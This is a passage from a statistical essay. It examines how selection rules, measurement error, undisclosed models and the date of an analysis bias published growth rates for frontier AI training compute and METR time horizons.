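The large developers also decide how much compute a run gets. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, reaching the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s. One million would be enough for dozens of simultaneous GPT-4-scale runs. With that much capacity, the size of the largest run depends on how the company divides its chips among training, experiments and serving users. Transformer attributes the recent pause in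 larger pretraining runs to a shortage of chips and to more efficient ways of turning compute into performance. Both causes affect several labs at once, whereas the models above treat the scatter of each release as independent.

On this view, frontier growth follows the leaders' budgets. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth of compute spending at 4x a year for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI. Growth at that pace can't continue indefinitely, but the drift model includes no such limit. In Epoch AI's illustration, the two companies hold 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples, so their share would reach about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow no faster than the industry's, however many smaller companies entered.

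Chance still plays a part when labs choose deliberately, because they do not know one another's plans exactly, chips arrive late, and some runs fail. The record is still the maximum of several uncertain plans, but the number of plans is closer to five than to 95. A random model may also still work when some of the same competitors return, as they do in athletics. *On the Records* (Berdahl, Bhat and colleagues, 2017) tracked the top 100 finishers in five major marathons and found that about one in seven had also finished in the top 100 the year before. The draws are therefore not independent, yet in several of the races the distribution of finishing times stayed much the same over long recent periods.

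For AI since 2023, the deliberate picture seems to describe the trend better. The largest runs have grown at about the same rate as the leading labs' computing power, while the number of notable models released has fallen. The random model remains useful for describing the scatter around that trend. If this is right, the entry term is now close to zero, and a fitted rate of 4x or 5x mostly measures growth in the budgets of a handful of companies and is weak evidence of how fast the typical model grows.

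### Data that could separate the two pictures

We cannot tell from records alone how much of frontier growth comes from growth in entry. Under Gumbel scatter, we can estimate g/b + r from the dates of records and b from their sizes. Multiplying the two gives frontier growth, g + b × r, but we cannot separate g from b × r using the records. Fast-improving models with constant entry can produce the same records as slowly improving models with rapidly growing entry.

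Berdahl and colleagues also found the two cases hard to distinguish, and proposed looking at successive waiting times between records. They expect these to be positively correlated if the competitors improve steadily and negatively correlated if the spread of results widens, and they count a growing population as an example of the second case. This test is of limited use here because in Yang's model, as Krug reports, one record does not change the chance of the next, and the same holds for a linear drift with Gumbel scatter. Berdahl and colleagues note that the test is difficult to apply to a series that omits attempts that did not set a record.

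Their marathon data show how much those attempts can add. The New York City course record fell 15% in its first five years and only another 5% over the next forty, so the record line looks almost flat after 1975. But the times of the top 100 finishers improved rapidly and drew closer together in the early 1980s, and then the gap between the leaders and the rest widened.

The equivalent for AI would be compute estimates for ordinary models as well as the largest ones. If entry drives the frontier, the gap between the record and the median model should widen by b × r a year. The number of models near the record is another check. With Gumbel scatter and a constant number of releases, the number of models a year within a factor of ten of the record settles at (g/b) × 10^(1/b). This is 2.8 with b at 1.8, close to Epoch AI's historical median of three, and about 14 with b at 1. Epoch AI's list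 of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, which is not limited to notable models, includes at least a dozen from 2024, when the record was 5×10²⁵. Either the spread has narrowed or the leading labs have converged on similar budgets, and in both cases the long-run value of b is a poor guide to recent years.

The most direct test would compare each lab's largest training run with the number of chips it had at the time. If labs choose run sizes based on their capacity, the two should rise together with little scatter. If run sizes have a large random element, they should vary widely even between labs with similar capacity. Epoch AI now publishes capacity estimates for five labs at the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025, but the test also needs the training compute of the leading models released since, and those figures are missing.

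## How the rule for choosing frontier models changes the estimate

Analysts have used several rules to decide which models count as frontier models, and the choice can change the estimated growth rate by more than the width of the published confidence intervals. From the same data, Epoch AI estimated growth of 5.3x a year under one rule and 3.7x a year under another. Projections from those two rates differ by a factor of nearly three after three years.

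### Four definitions of the frontier

The strictest rule keeps only record-setting models. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) applied it to 123 models released between 1952 and 2022 and found 26 records, after leaving out two models they considered outliers. They advise against fitting a trend to records, because a few unusually expensive projects are likely to dominate it.

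A looser rule also admits some models below the record. *Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, kept models that used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record-holder. A footnote in Epoch AI's analysis describes these as models within 10% of the record, but that would require at least 90% as much compute.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, study a similar rule, a regulatory threshold that would cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is 14 to 16 such models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of that year's largest run accounted for about 90% of the training compute of all notable models in their data.

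A third definition compares each model with its contemporaries. Sevilla and colleagues took the models published within two years of a given model and calculated the mean and standard deviation of their log compute. A model counted as large-scale if it was at least 0.76 standard deviations above that mean. They picked out the large models by eye, then chose the threshold that reproduced their selection. If log compute is normally distributed, the rule keeps roughly the top fifth of models in each period. In their data, it kept 20 of the 83 models from 2016 to 2022. Because the window includes models published afterward, later releases can change whether a model counts.

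The top-N rule, which Epoch AI adopted in 2024, selects frontier models by rank instead of distance. Epoch AI sets N at 10 in its documentation but uses the top 5 for language models on its dashboard. The rules differ most in how a single giant training run affects them.

| Rule | A model counts if | Effect of one giant run |
|---|---|---|
| Strict records | It is larger than every earlier model | No later model counts until one beats the giant |
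| Near-records | It used at least 10% of the record | The bar rises to a tenth of the giant |
| Two-year window | It is 0.76 standard deviations above the mean | The mean and spread rise for models within two years |
| Top N | It is among the N largest at release | The giant takes one of the N places |

Epoch AI's database also labels models above 10²³ FLOP as large-scale, but this fixed threshold would be a poor basis for estimating a trend. If the upper tail of log compute is exponential, the log compute of models above a high fixed threshold exceeds it by the same average amount at every date. A trend line fitted to these models would be almost flat until typical models came close to the threshold, however fast the compute of typical models was growing.

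### Near-records in statistics

Statisticians have a theory for the near-record rule. An observation is a δ-record if it exceeds the previous maximum plus a fixed amount δ. When δ is zero, a δ-record is an ordinary record. *Asymptotic normality for the counting process of weak records and δ-records* (2007) uses this definition and connects it to the older idea of near-records, which are observations within a fixed distance below the current record. When δ is negative, the δ-records include both the records and the near-records.

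Lohn's rule corresponds to δ = −1 if compute is measured in orders of magnitude, or −2.30 in natural logs. Gouet and colleagues derived the probability of a δ-record in the linear drift model with Gumbel scatter. In the notation used for ordinary records, it is

p_n = 1 / (1 + e^(δ/b) × (α + α² + ... + α^(n−1)))

The only new element is the factor e^(δ/b), which reduces the weight of every earlier rival. In the running example, with 20 releases a year, typical growth of 4x and b at 1.8, the factor is 0.28, so the earlier models together count as 7.0 rivals instead of the 25.4 for a strict record. One release in eight is then a near-record, or about 2.5 a year, compared with one strict record every sixteen months.

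With b at 0.9, half of all releases qualify, so how selective the rule is depends on the spread between models, which analysts do not know well. If b is 1, the earlier long-run formula for a field with very many releases gives 14 models a year within a factor of ten of the record. That is close to Kumar and Manning's forecast and suggests that b is near the lower end of the range used so far.

The near-record rule has the same start-up problem as strict records. When b is 1.8, the eleventh release in a series has a 31% chance of qualifying, but this eventually settles at 12% for later releases.

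Near-records provide more data, and *Estimating hazard rates from δ-records in discrete distributions* (2025) notes that adding them to the records has improved parametric inference, which means estimating the few numbers that define an assumed distribution. Those methods include the selection rule in the calculation. Ordinary least squares leaves it out, so a larger sample of near-records narrows the interval around an estimate that may still be biased.

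### Different growth rates from the same data

Epoch AI's main comparison of the rules uses data up to May 2024, so it doesn't cover later models such as Grok 3 and Grok 4. The database then held 333 compute estimates for notable models released since 2010, compared with 98 in the 2022 study.

| Sample | Period | Growth a year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x–4.6x |
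| Top 10 at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9x–5.7x |
| Two-year-window rule | 2010 to May 2024 | 3.7x | 3.4x–4.0x |
| Top 10, without two AlphaGo models | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x | 3.6x–4.9x |
| All notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x | 7.4x–12.2x |
| Top 10 language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1x–7.3x |
| Five flagship GPT models | Not stated | 10.9x | 4.0x–62.6x |

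The intervals for the top-10 and two-year-window rules do not overlap, although both rules are meant to describe the frontier over the same period. Each interval covers only the uncertainty that remains after the analyst has chosen a rule.

Most of the disagreement probably comes from the early years. Over the whole period, growth of 5.3x a year produces a total rise more than a hundred times larger than growth of 3.7x a year. Both rules include the largest recent models, so the two lines must diverge mainly at the 2010 end. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in training costs. Most of the three alternatives it compared with the top-10 rule gave similar trends, but a rule based on distance from the overall compute trend left out many early models and gave a flatter line.

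The start-up effect is a likely cause, because the top-10 rule had few earlier models to rank against in 2010. Apart from low outliers, the 2022 dataset contained only 19 models from before 2010, spanning nearly six decades. In 2010, a new model had to beat the tenth-largest of about 20 models, most of them very small, whereas by 2024 it had to rank among the ten largest of several hundred. A fit that starts in 2018 probably has enough earlier history to avoid the effect, but one that starts in 2010 does not.

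The two-year-window rule avoids this problem by keeping roughly the same fraction of models in every period. If the spread is constant, the models it selects grow at the same rate as the typical model. The results fit this, since the rule's estimate of 3.7x is much closer to the 4.1x for all notable models than to the 5.3x for the top 10. The rule therefore comes closer to measuring typical growth, although that was not its original purpose.

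The growth in the number of models could account for the whole gap between 4.1x and 5.3x. The gap is 0.26 a year in natural logs. With the number of notable models growing 18% a year, the entry term b × r would equal the gap if b were 1.55. Choosing b to fit the gap doesn't prove that entry explains it, but 1.55 is within the range used so far, so growth of 5.3x is possible even if the leading developers scaled no faster than everyone else.

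### The slowdown around 2018

After 2018, the growth rate for top-10 models is about the same as the rate for all notable models. Epoch AI concludes that frontier growth slowed. It tentatively suggests that developers at first ran experiments that were small for the hardware available, but that growth beyond about 10²² FLOP required large dedicated clusters.

Lohn also found a slowdown. A line with a change of slope fitted the near-record models much better than a straight line. Its Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that falls with a closer fit and rises with additional parameters, was lower by 32. Lohn treats a difference above 5 as strong evidence.

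A fading start-up effect would also look like a slowdown, even if no developer changed its plans. Both the near-record rule and the top-10 rule produce this effect, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a real slowdown than it seems. Epoch AI found no robust change of slope among all notable models, as one would expect if selection caused part of the slowdown in the frontier sample. Lohn also thought growth across all models might be smoother, but noted that testing this would require a representative dataset.

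Selection is unlikely to explain all of the apparent slowdown. Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute doubled every 3.7 months, or grew 9.5x a year, across all 31 models in their dataset from September 2012 to December 2017, whether or not the models were near the record. But the sample is small, and the 95% interval for the doubling time is 2.8 to 6.2 months. A 6.2-month doubling time means growth of 3.8x a year, slightly below the 4.2x measured at the frontier since 2018, so the sample suggests a real slowdown but does not prove one.

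### Choosing by subject or by name

Restricting the sample to language models is also a selection rule. Training compute for all notable language models grew 9.5x a year from June 2017, and a straight line through the top 10 gives almost the same rate, 10.0x. The top-10 filter changes the rate so little that the rapid growth is probably real. Epoch AI attributes it to language models starting small and catching up with the rest of the field around 2020. The 5x a year headline figure on its dashboard starts in 2020, so it excludes most of that catch-up.

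The five flagship GPT models are the extreme case. Picking a famous product line in hindsight selects the projects a company chose to scale up, and five models are so few that the top of the interval is more than 15 times the bottom. Epoch AI considers this trend very noisy and thinks a slowing curve would fit better. Lohn used the GPT series as evidence of a slowdown, because the gaps between the first four main versions grew from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000. Both the fast average and the slowdown come from the same few models. The broader sample of OpenAI's top models gives 5.3x a year, with an interval of 2.5x to 10.2x.

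### AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero

The best-known outliers in the data are AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two systems that DeepMind built in 2017 to play Go. Most of their training compute went into simulating games to generate data. In the 2022 dataset, AlphaGo Master used about 22 times as much compute as any earlier model. A few months later, AlphaGo Zero used twice as much as AlphaGo Master, and it kept the record until 2021.

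Two early studies summarised by Sevilla and colleagues show how much the position of such an outlier matters. OpenAI's analysis of 15 systems from 2012 to 2018 found a doubling time of 3.4 months, or growth of 11.5x a year. Lyzhov added later models and found a doubling time of more than two years between 2018 and 2020, or less than 1.4x a year. AlphaGo Zero came near the end of OpenAI's series and steepened its trend, whereas Lyzhov measured later growth from AlphaGo Zero's level. By Lyzhov's estimate, GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, so growth appeared to have stalled.

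A gap of 1.5x is smaller than the likely error in the estimates. In the 2022 dataset, GPT-3 did not beat AlphaGo Zero. GPT-3 therefore counts as a record, as it does in the line from GPT-3 to Grok 4, only if the analyst leaves out the AlphaGo models.

Sevilla and colleagues fitted the records from 2016 to 2022 with and without the two AlphaGo models. Excluding them increases the sample from seven models to nine, because later models that had fallen short of AlphaGo Zero become records. It also shortens the doubling time from 8.5 months to 7.5 months, which raises growth from 2.7x to 3.0x a year. The paper's text gives a doubling time of about one year with the AlphaGo models, but its table does not support that figure. The 95% interval for growth changes far more than the central estimate. It is about 2x to 40x a year with the two models and about 2x to 4x without them.

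One early outlier can greatly change such a fit. Suppose seven records are evenly spaced over five years and lie exactly on a trend of 4x a year. If the first is ten times too large, the least-squares estimate falls to 3.0x. With 63 evenly spaced models, the same error lowers it only to 3.8x. In the real data, an early outlier also keeps later, smaller models off the list of records, as AlphaGo Zero did.

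Epoch AI's top-10 sample is large enough that the AlphaGo models barely affect a straight line fitted from 2010, which gives 5.3x with or without them. They matter more when the fit allows the trend to change. The next table gives growth after the change, with the BIC in brackets.

| Shape of the trend | With AlphaGo models | Without AlphaGo models |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 5.26x (239.3) | 5.30x (222.4) |
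| Change of slope, no jump | 3.33x (201.4) | 4.17x (201.5) |
| Change of slope with a jump | 4.35x (195.1) | 4.82x (203.2) |

The usual comparison is between 3.3x and 4.2x, both from the middle row. In that row, the trend lines before and after the change must meet, so the two giant AlphaGo models just before 2018 raise the meeting point and flatten the later line. If the trend can jump, the later line can start lower, and the AlphaGo models have less effect.

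With the AlphaGo models included, the BIC favours the version with a jump, which gives 4.35x, though Epoch AI's main text nevertheless presents 3.3x as the rate from the best fit. Without the AlphaGo models, the BIC slightly favours the version without a jump, which gives 4.17x. With the best-fitting shape in each case, including AlphaGo makes almost no difference to recent growth. The headline estimate of 4.2x is reasonable, but the choice of trend shape affects the estimate as much as the two outliers do.

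Whether to exclude unusual models depends on the question. A forecast of the largest training run of any kind should include them, but they are a poor guide to general-purpose models, which is Epoch AI's reason for leaving them out. Removing them after seeing their effect on the trend is risky, because the analyst may notice the outliers that worsen the fit and miss those that improve it. A rule set in advance, such as including only language models, avoids this problem.

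### Stability across values of N

Epoch AI prefers the top-N rule because it is simple and less sensitive to outliers and to models with low compute. Cottier and colleagues add that the two-year-window and similar rules depend on how thoroughly researchers have collected data on ordinary models. Adding a hundred small models to the database would change the mean and the spread, and therefore the list of frontier models under those rules, but it would leave the top 10 unchanged. This is an advantage because the database has tripled in size and is still incomplete.

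Epoch AI also tested whether the choice of N matters. For every N from 5 to 20, the growth rate from 2010 to May 2024 was between 5.15x and 5.44x a year. This rules out the possibility that the analysts happened to choose an N that gave an unusual answer. But the 16 results are not independent, because every model in the top 5 is also in the top 20.

A more serious limitation is that the record-statistics model predicts this stability even if every estimate is biased. With Gumbel scatter, and N small compared with the number of competitive models, the Nth-largest model so far lies below the record by an average of about

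b × (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/(N−1))

in natural logs. With b at 0.9, the fifth-largest is about 7 times smaller than the record and the tenth-largest about 13 times smaller. Once the series has settled, these gaps no longer change, so the thresholds for all values of N rise in parallel with the record. If a growing number of models raises the record faster than typical compute, it raises the top 5 and the top 20 faster too. Agreement across N therefore cannot show whether the rule measures growth in the models themselves or growth in the number of models.

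The older rule's estimates also changed little with the threshold. Sevilla and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.76, 0.6 and 0.54 standard deviations and found growth of 2.0x to 2.2x a year among large-scale models from 2016 to 2022. But Epoch AI later replaced the rule, and its growth estimate for the top 10 models since 2018 is about twice as high. The periods differ, so the change of rule may not explain all of the difference.

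Epoch AI says it tested N from 1 to 20, but its published table starts at 5, so there is no reported result for strict records (N = 1), the case in which AlphaGo Zero would matter most. Cottier and colleagues tried N = 3 and found a similar slope, but they measured training costs rather than compute, and only for models released from October 2015 to the end of 2023.

A better test would hold the number of models per year constant, since changing N leaves the growth in that number in place. An analyst could randomly remove models from the later years until each year had the same number, and then rank the remaining models again. If the top-10 rate fell from 5.3x towards the 4.1x of all notable models, the growing number of models would explain much of the gap. If it stayed near 5.3x, the largest models did grow faster than the rest.

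## Measurement error, undisclosed models and the date of the analysis

Every rule for choosing frontier models ranks them by estimated compute. An error in an estimate changes the model's position on the chart and can also determine whether the model is selected. Models with overestimated compute are selected more often than those with underestimated compute, so the selected models used less compute, on average, than estimated.

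### The winner's curse

The largest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

Suppose five models took exactly the same compute to train, and researchers estimate each one independently to within a factor of 2 (one standard deviation). In natural logs the standard deviation of the error is ln 2 = 0.693. The largest of five draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.163 standard deviations above the mean, so the apparent record is too high by a factor of

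e^(1.163 × 0.693) = 2.2

No single estimate in this example is biased. The excess appears only because the analyst picks the largest.

Real models differ in size, which limits the damage, because a model can also come out on top by being large. If true log compute varies normally with standard deviation τ, and the errors have standard deviation σ, the average excess among five models is, in natural logs,

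1.163 × σ² / √(σ² + τ²)

With the same factor-of-2 error, the apparent record is 1.5 times too high if the models are as widely spread as b = 0.9 implies, and 1.3 times too high at b = 1.8. The overestimate is largest when the contenders are close together, as in 2024, when at least a dozen models were within a factor of five of the record.

If the error stays the same from year to year, it raises every apparent record by about the same factor, so the fitted line is too high but its slope is right. An error that grows over time makes the line too steep. Suppose the error rises from a factor of 1.2 to a factor of 2 over five years. The factor by which the highest estimate among five equal models overstates their true value then rises from 1.2 to 2.2, which adds about 13% to each year's growth. True growth of 5.0x a year would appear to be about 5.6x.

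An overestimated record also keeps some later models from counting as records. When the frontier grows 5x a year, a record overestimated by a factor of two stands about five months too long.

### How Epoch AI estimates undisclosed compute

The estimates have probably become less certain, because developers now publish less about their largest models. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its database, researchers enter the developer's own figure if there is one. Otherwise they prefer to count operations, which for a language model comes to roughly

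compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens × passes over the data

Parameters are the model's internal numbers, and tokens are the short pieces of text it reads. Each token takes about two operations per parameter in the forward pass through the model and four in the backward pass. The hardware calculation described earlier is the second choice because it usually requires a guess about utilisation, which is typically 30–50% in large runs.

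For models with neither kind of information, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve of score against compute for each benchmark, using models whose compute is known, and reads off the compute that matches the new model's score. This method gave 1.6×10²⁵ FLOP for Claude 3 Opus and 3.6×10²⁵ for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The estimate for Claude Opus 4, 1.5×10²⁶, starts from the Claude 3.5 Sonnet figure, so any error in that figure carries over.

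Each model's confidence label in the database stands for a 90% range. The last two columns below convert these ranges into standard deviations and apply the five-model calculation, assuming errors in log compute are normal.

| Label | 90% range | One standard deviation | Excess of the largest of five equal models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within 3x | 2.0x | 2.2x |
| Likely | Within 10x | 4.1x | 5.1x |
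| Speculative | Within 31x | 8.1x | 11x |

The factor-of-2 example therefore corresponds to the best of the three labels. GPT-4 has the worst label, which taken literally puts its compute anywhere from 6×10²³ to 6×10²⁶ FLOP. The upper end is above the estimate for Grok 4. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, because the label describes the least certain of three values (compute, parameters and dataset size), which may not be compute.

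Unlike independent errors, errors that many models share produce no winner's curse, but they bias the estimated growth rate if they change over time. This can happen when compute is imputed from benchmark scores, because a developer with better algorithms gets a higher score from the same compute. Epoch AI reduced the problem for leading models of 2024 by comparing them only with models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. If algorithms keep improving and the comparison group does not, the method will overestimate compute by more each year.

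Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) points out that labs also choose how much compute to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. A lab with better algorithms may stop at a modest size because it is already ahead, or the firms with the largest datasets may also have the best algorithms. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of algorithmic progress of 45% a year. An ordinary regression estimated 93% when better algorithms went with less data (a correlation of −0.5) and 16.5% when they went with more (+0.5). The size of these errors depends on the assumed spread between labs, but the simulation shows the risk of inferring compute from algorithmic quality, or the reverse. Anthropic's disclosure that some of its frontier-pushing models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP fits the first case, and benchmark imputation would probably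 overestimate the compute of such models.

### What a flat public record can show

In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed no training run larger than Grok 4's. If the record had kept growing 5x a year after Grok 4, it would have reached about 3.3×10²⁷ FLOP by then. However, in *Frontier training compute*, Poleg plots the running maximum from the same database and warns that later additions can change the figures for recent months.

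Some developers could have made a larger run without publishing its size. The largest known data centre, which Amazon operates for Anthropic at New Carlisle, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at its peak, so at 40% utilisation the whole site could repeat Grok 4's training in three weeks and reach 3.3×10²⁷ FLOP in about four and a half months. An undisclosed run somewhat larger than Grok 4's is therefore plausible, but one that kept the record on the 5x trend would have needed most of this site for months, or several sites together.

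Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, so money was not the obstacle. But Epoch AI also found that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is only 3.3x a year.

The pause may also be real. Chips were generally scarce, and Transformer reports that companies also lacked enough of them in one place for a much larger run. Bigger sites have since eased that constraint.

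Anthropic's statement about its 2026 models covers only most of them, so it doesn't settle the matter. In a reply to backslashN, the LessWrong user Vladimir_Nesov noted that the statement is compatible with the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Claude Opus 5.5, having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

The linear drift model gives a way to judge how informative the flat record is. With Gumbel scatter the long-run record rate, g/b, does not depend on the number of releases, so a constant share of missing models lowers the line without changing its slope or making records rarer. A fall in disclosure is different, because the remaining known models have to beat a record from a time when more models were known. If only a share q of models have known compute after the last record, the chance of seeing no new record for T years is

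1 / (1 + q × (e^(gT/b) − 1))

With q = 1, this is the formula used earlier for the wait after Grok 4. The table gives the chance of a fourteen-month gap if typical growth continues at 4x a year.

| Share of models with known compute | b = 1.8 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 41% | 17% |
| Half | 58% | 28% |
| One tenth | 87% | 67% |

Almost every leading model of the past year lacks an estimate, so the bottom row is probably closest to the truth. In that case, a long gap in the public record is the most likely outcome even if the frontier has kept its pace. The calculation also assumes that models go missing at random. If developers are more secretive about their largest runs, the gap is even weaker evidence of a slowdown.

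Falling disclosure has the same effect as a shrinking field of competitors, so the entry formula above applies with a negative rate. If the share of models that are known fell steadily from 100% to 10% over five years, with b at 0.9, the estimate would be 3.3x a year for a frontier that grew 5x a year. This effect is larger than the 13% from the growing error above and has the opposite sign.

### Choosing the date

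The date of an analysis can bias it in two ways. One occurs when a striking new model prompts the analysis. Under Gumbel scatter, a record set on a date fixed in advance is no higher above the trend than the running maximum usually is. But if the analyst waits for a model that beats the old record by at least a factor J, the new model's compute could be divided by J and still be a record. This reduced value lies at the usual height on average, so the model's actual compute is on average J times too high.

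With J = 3 and a six-year series, growth of 4x a year is estimated as 4.8x when measured between the end points. This probably inflated the estimate in OpenAI's 2018 analysis, whose series ended soon after the 22-fold jump to AlphaGo Master. Researchers have also had little time to refine their estimate for a new record-holder, so the winner's curse adds to the error. Analysts can avoid the bias from ending on a jump by fixing the date of the analysis beforehand, for instance by updating every quarter whether or not there is a new record.

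The other bias comes from ending the line at the last record. This overstates growth because it fits the whole rise into too short a period. In the drift model, the time since the last record averages b/g, which is 1.3 years with b at 1.8 and eight months with b at 0.9. If true growth is 4x a year for six years and the time since the last record is average, the estimate is 5.9x a year with b at 1.8 and 4.7x with b at 0.9.

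Extending the line to the day of the analysis removes this bias, which lowers the estimated growth since GPT-3 from 4.3x to 3.2x a year when the period runs to September 2026. The correction assumes that no model has broken the record since the last known one. If a leading model has no compute estimate, we can't tell whether it fell short of the record, and counting it as a failure makes the estimated rate too low if it did set one. The likelihood methods described later treat non-records as censored observations, known only to lie below the record, but this works only for releases that analysts have good reason to place below it. For compute since mid-2025, 3.2x and 4.3x are better read as the results of two assumptions about the missing models than as competing measurements.

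### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known growth rate for AI capabilities. Its data have the same problems in a different setting, but METR has the advantage of running the measurements itself. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human needs to complete tasks on which the model has a 50% success rate.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, paid professionals to attempt tasks lasting from seconds to many hours, mostly in software. They then ran 13 AI models about eight times on each task. For each model they fitted a curve of success rate against the logarithm of human time, and took the time at which the curve crossed 50% as the model's horizon. They then fitted a line to the log horizons against release date. The horizon doubled every 212 days (95% interval 171 to 249) from 2019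 to early 2025, or 3.3x a year.

That interval comes from 10,000 bootstrap samples in which Kwa and colleagues redrew groups of tasks, then tasks, then attempts, but not models. It therefore leaves out uncertainty from the choice of models, most of which METR had evaluated earlier for other purposes. That choice matters a great deal over short periods. A fit to only the 2024 models, on the longer tasks, gave a doubling time of about three months.

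Chance in the selection of tasks affects the slope less than one might expect, because every model faces the same tasks. An unusually easy set raises all the horizons together, which shifts the line up without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, confirmed that errors in the human times also have little effect on the slope. Allowing for them widened the intervals of the individual horizons by 14%, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The check did not test whether METR's stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, which would make the human times on long tasks too short and could make the doubling time wrong as well.

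Errors that affect only the leading model are more dangerous. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is an example. According to Wikiwand, METR first put its horizon at 14.5 hours, then at about 12 after correcting a modelling mistake. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, which on a log scale is a standard deviation of roughly a factor of 1.9, close to the five-model example. For Claude Opus 4.5, released about two and a half months earlier, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists 4.9 hours with an interval of 2.7 to 10.4, or a factor of 1.4. The error grew as the best models approached the upper limit of the task suite. Cotra reports that only 19 of the software tasks had an estimated length above eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

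A March 2026 note by METR traces part of the error to the winner's curse. The human times are noisy, so the tasks that appear longest are probably shorter than recorded, and a model that solves them gets too much credit. To estimate the effect, the author added more noise to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25–40%, though the author stresses that the uncertainty is very large. The horizons of models before Opus 4.5 barely changed. Because the error inflates mainly the newest models' horizons, it makes the trend look steeper. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 59 minutes in early 2025, to Opus 4.6 a year later, the horizon grew about 12-fold as published and about 8-fold with the correction.

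A few tasks also had a large effect on the leading model's estimate. When the author left out the publicly available tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 12 hours to just over 7, while the horizons of most other models changed by 5–10%. Nearly all of the drop came from four machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and METR regards the result as a sign of how noisy the estimates are.

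The most capable model may be missing from the data. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its reports are not "a complete record of the most capable models". METR can't test every release, favours models that matter for judging the risks of autonomous AI, and needs at least one to two weeks per evaluation. In mid-2026 it had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. It also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its task suite. A flat stretch in METR's chart can therefore mean that progress stopped, that the next model wasn't tested, or that the task suite couldn't reliably measure longer horizons.

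The estimate also depends on the date of the analysis. A personal newsletter by akimakimov, in *AGI Progress Journal*, reports that METR's doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 to 123 days with the February 2026 update, which added Opus 4.6. Part of the fall came from a revision of METR's method rather than from the new record. The newsletter's own fit to the last six months gave a doubling time of 45.5 days, or growth of about 260x a year, but a trend that short is not a sound basis for extrapolation when it ends at a record.

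Unlike compute, where a FLOP is the same unit at every scale, time horizons lack a consistent unit. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks barely got harder for the models between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through the easy range mainly in 2024, which may explain some of that year's fast growth. It cannot explain fast growth since, because difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time above 30 minutes.

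*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, reports that capabilities are getting harder to measure, so measurement error will probably matter more from here on. So far, it probably explains only part of the acceleration. A doubling time of 123 days means growth of 7.8x a year, against 3.3x in the original paper. For error alone to produce that gap, the overestimate would have to grow 2.4-fold every year, but the noise correction for Opus 4.6 is a factor of 1.3 to 1.7 in total. The choice of models is harder to rule out, because a line through the record-holders can steepen while the typical model improves at its old pace. METR publishes its earlier raw data, and refitting the trend to every model it has tested, with and without the record-holders, would show how much the choice matters.

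## Why the ordinary bootstrap fails for maxima, and what replaces it

A confidence interval for a growth rate should account for the uncertainty that comes from the choice of models. Most published intervals for AI growth rates come from the bootstrap, which is reliable for averages and many quantities built from them. But it fails for the largest value in a sample, however much data there is, and a frontier consists of largest values.

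### What it means for a bootstrap to work

If someone collected a dataset again, its mean or maximum would come out slightly different. Statisticians call the distribution of these results the sampling distribution, and a confidence interval depends on it. An analyst has only one dataset, so the bootstrap treats that dataset as the whole population, draws new samples from it, and recomputes the mean or maximum for each. It then uses the scatter of the recomputed values around the observed value to estimate the scatter of the observed value around the truth.

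A bootstrap is consistent if this substitution becomes exact with enough data. Formally, the difference between the bootstrap distribution and the sampling distribution must converge to zero as the sample and the resample grow (Fukuchi, 1994, *Bootstrapping extremes of random variables*). A consistent method can still give poor intervals in small samples, but an inconsistent one gives the wrong distribution however large the sample is.

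### The largest of a uniform sample

Peter Bickel and David Freedman published the standard counterexample in 1981. Suppose n observations fall uniformly between 0 and an unknown upper limit θ. The natural estimate of θ is the largest observation, M, which always falls a little short. The shortfall exceeds tθ/n only if all n observations lie below θ(1 − t/n), so

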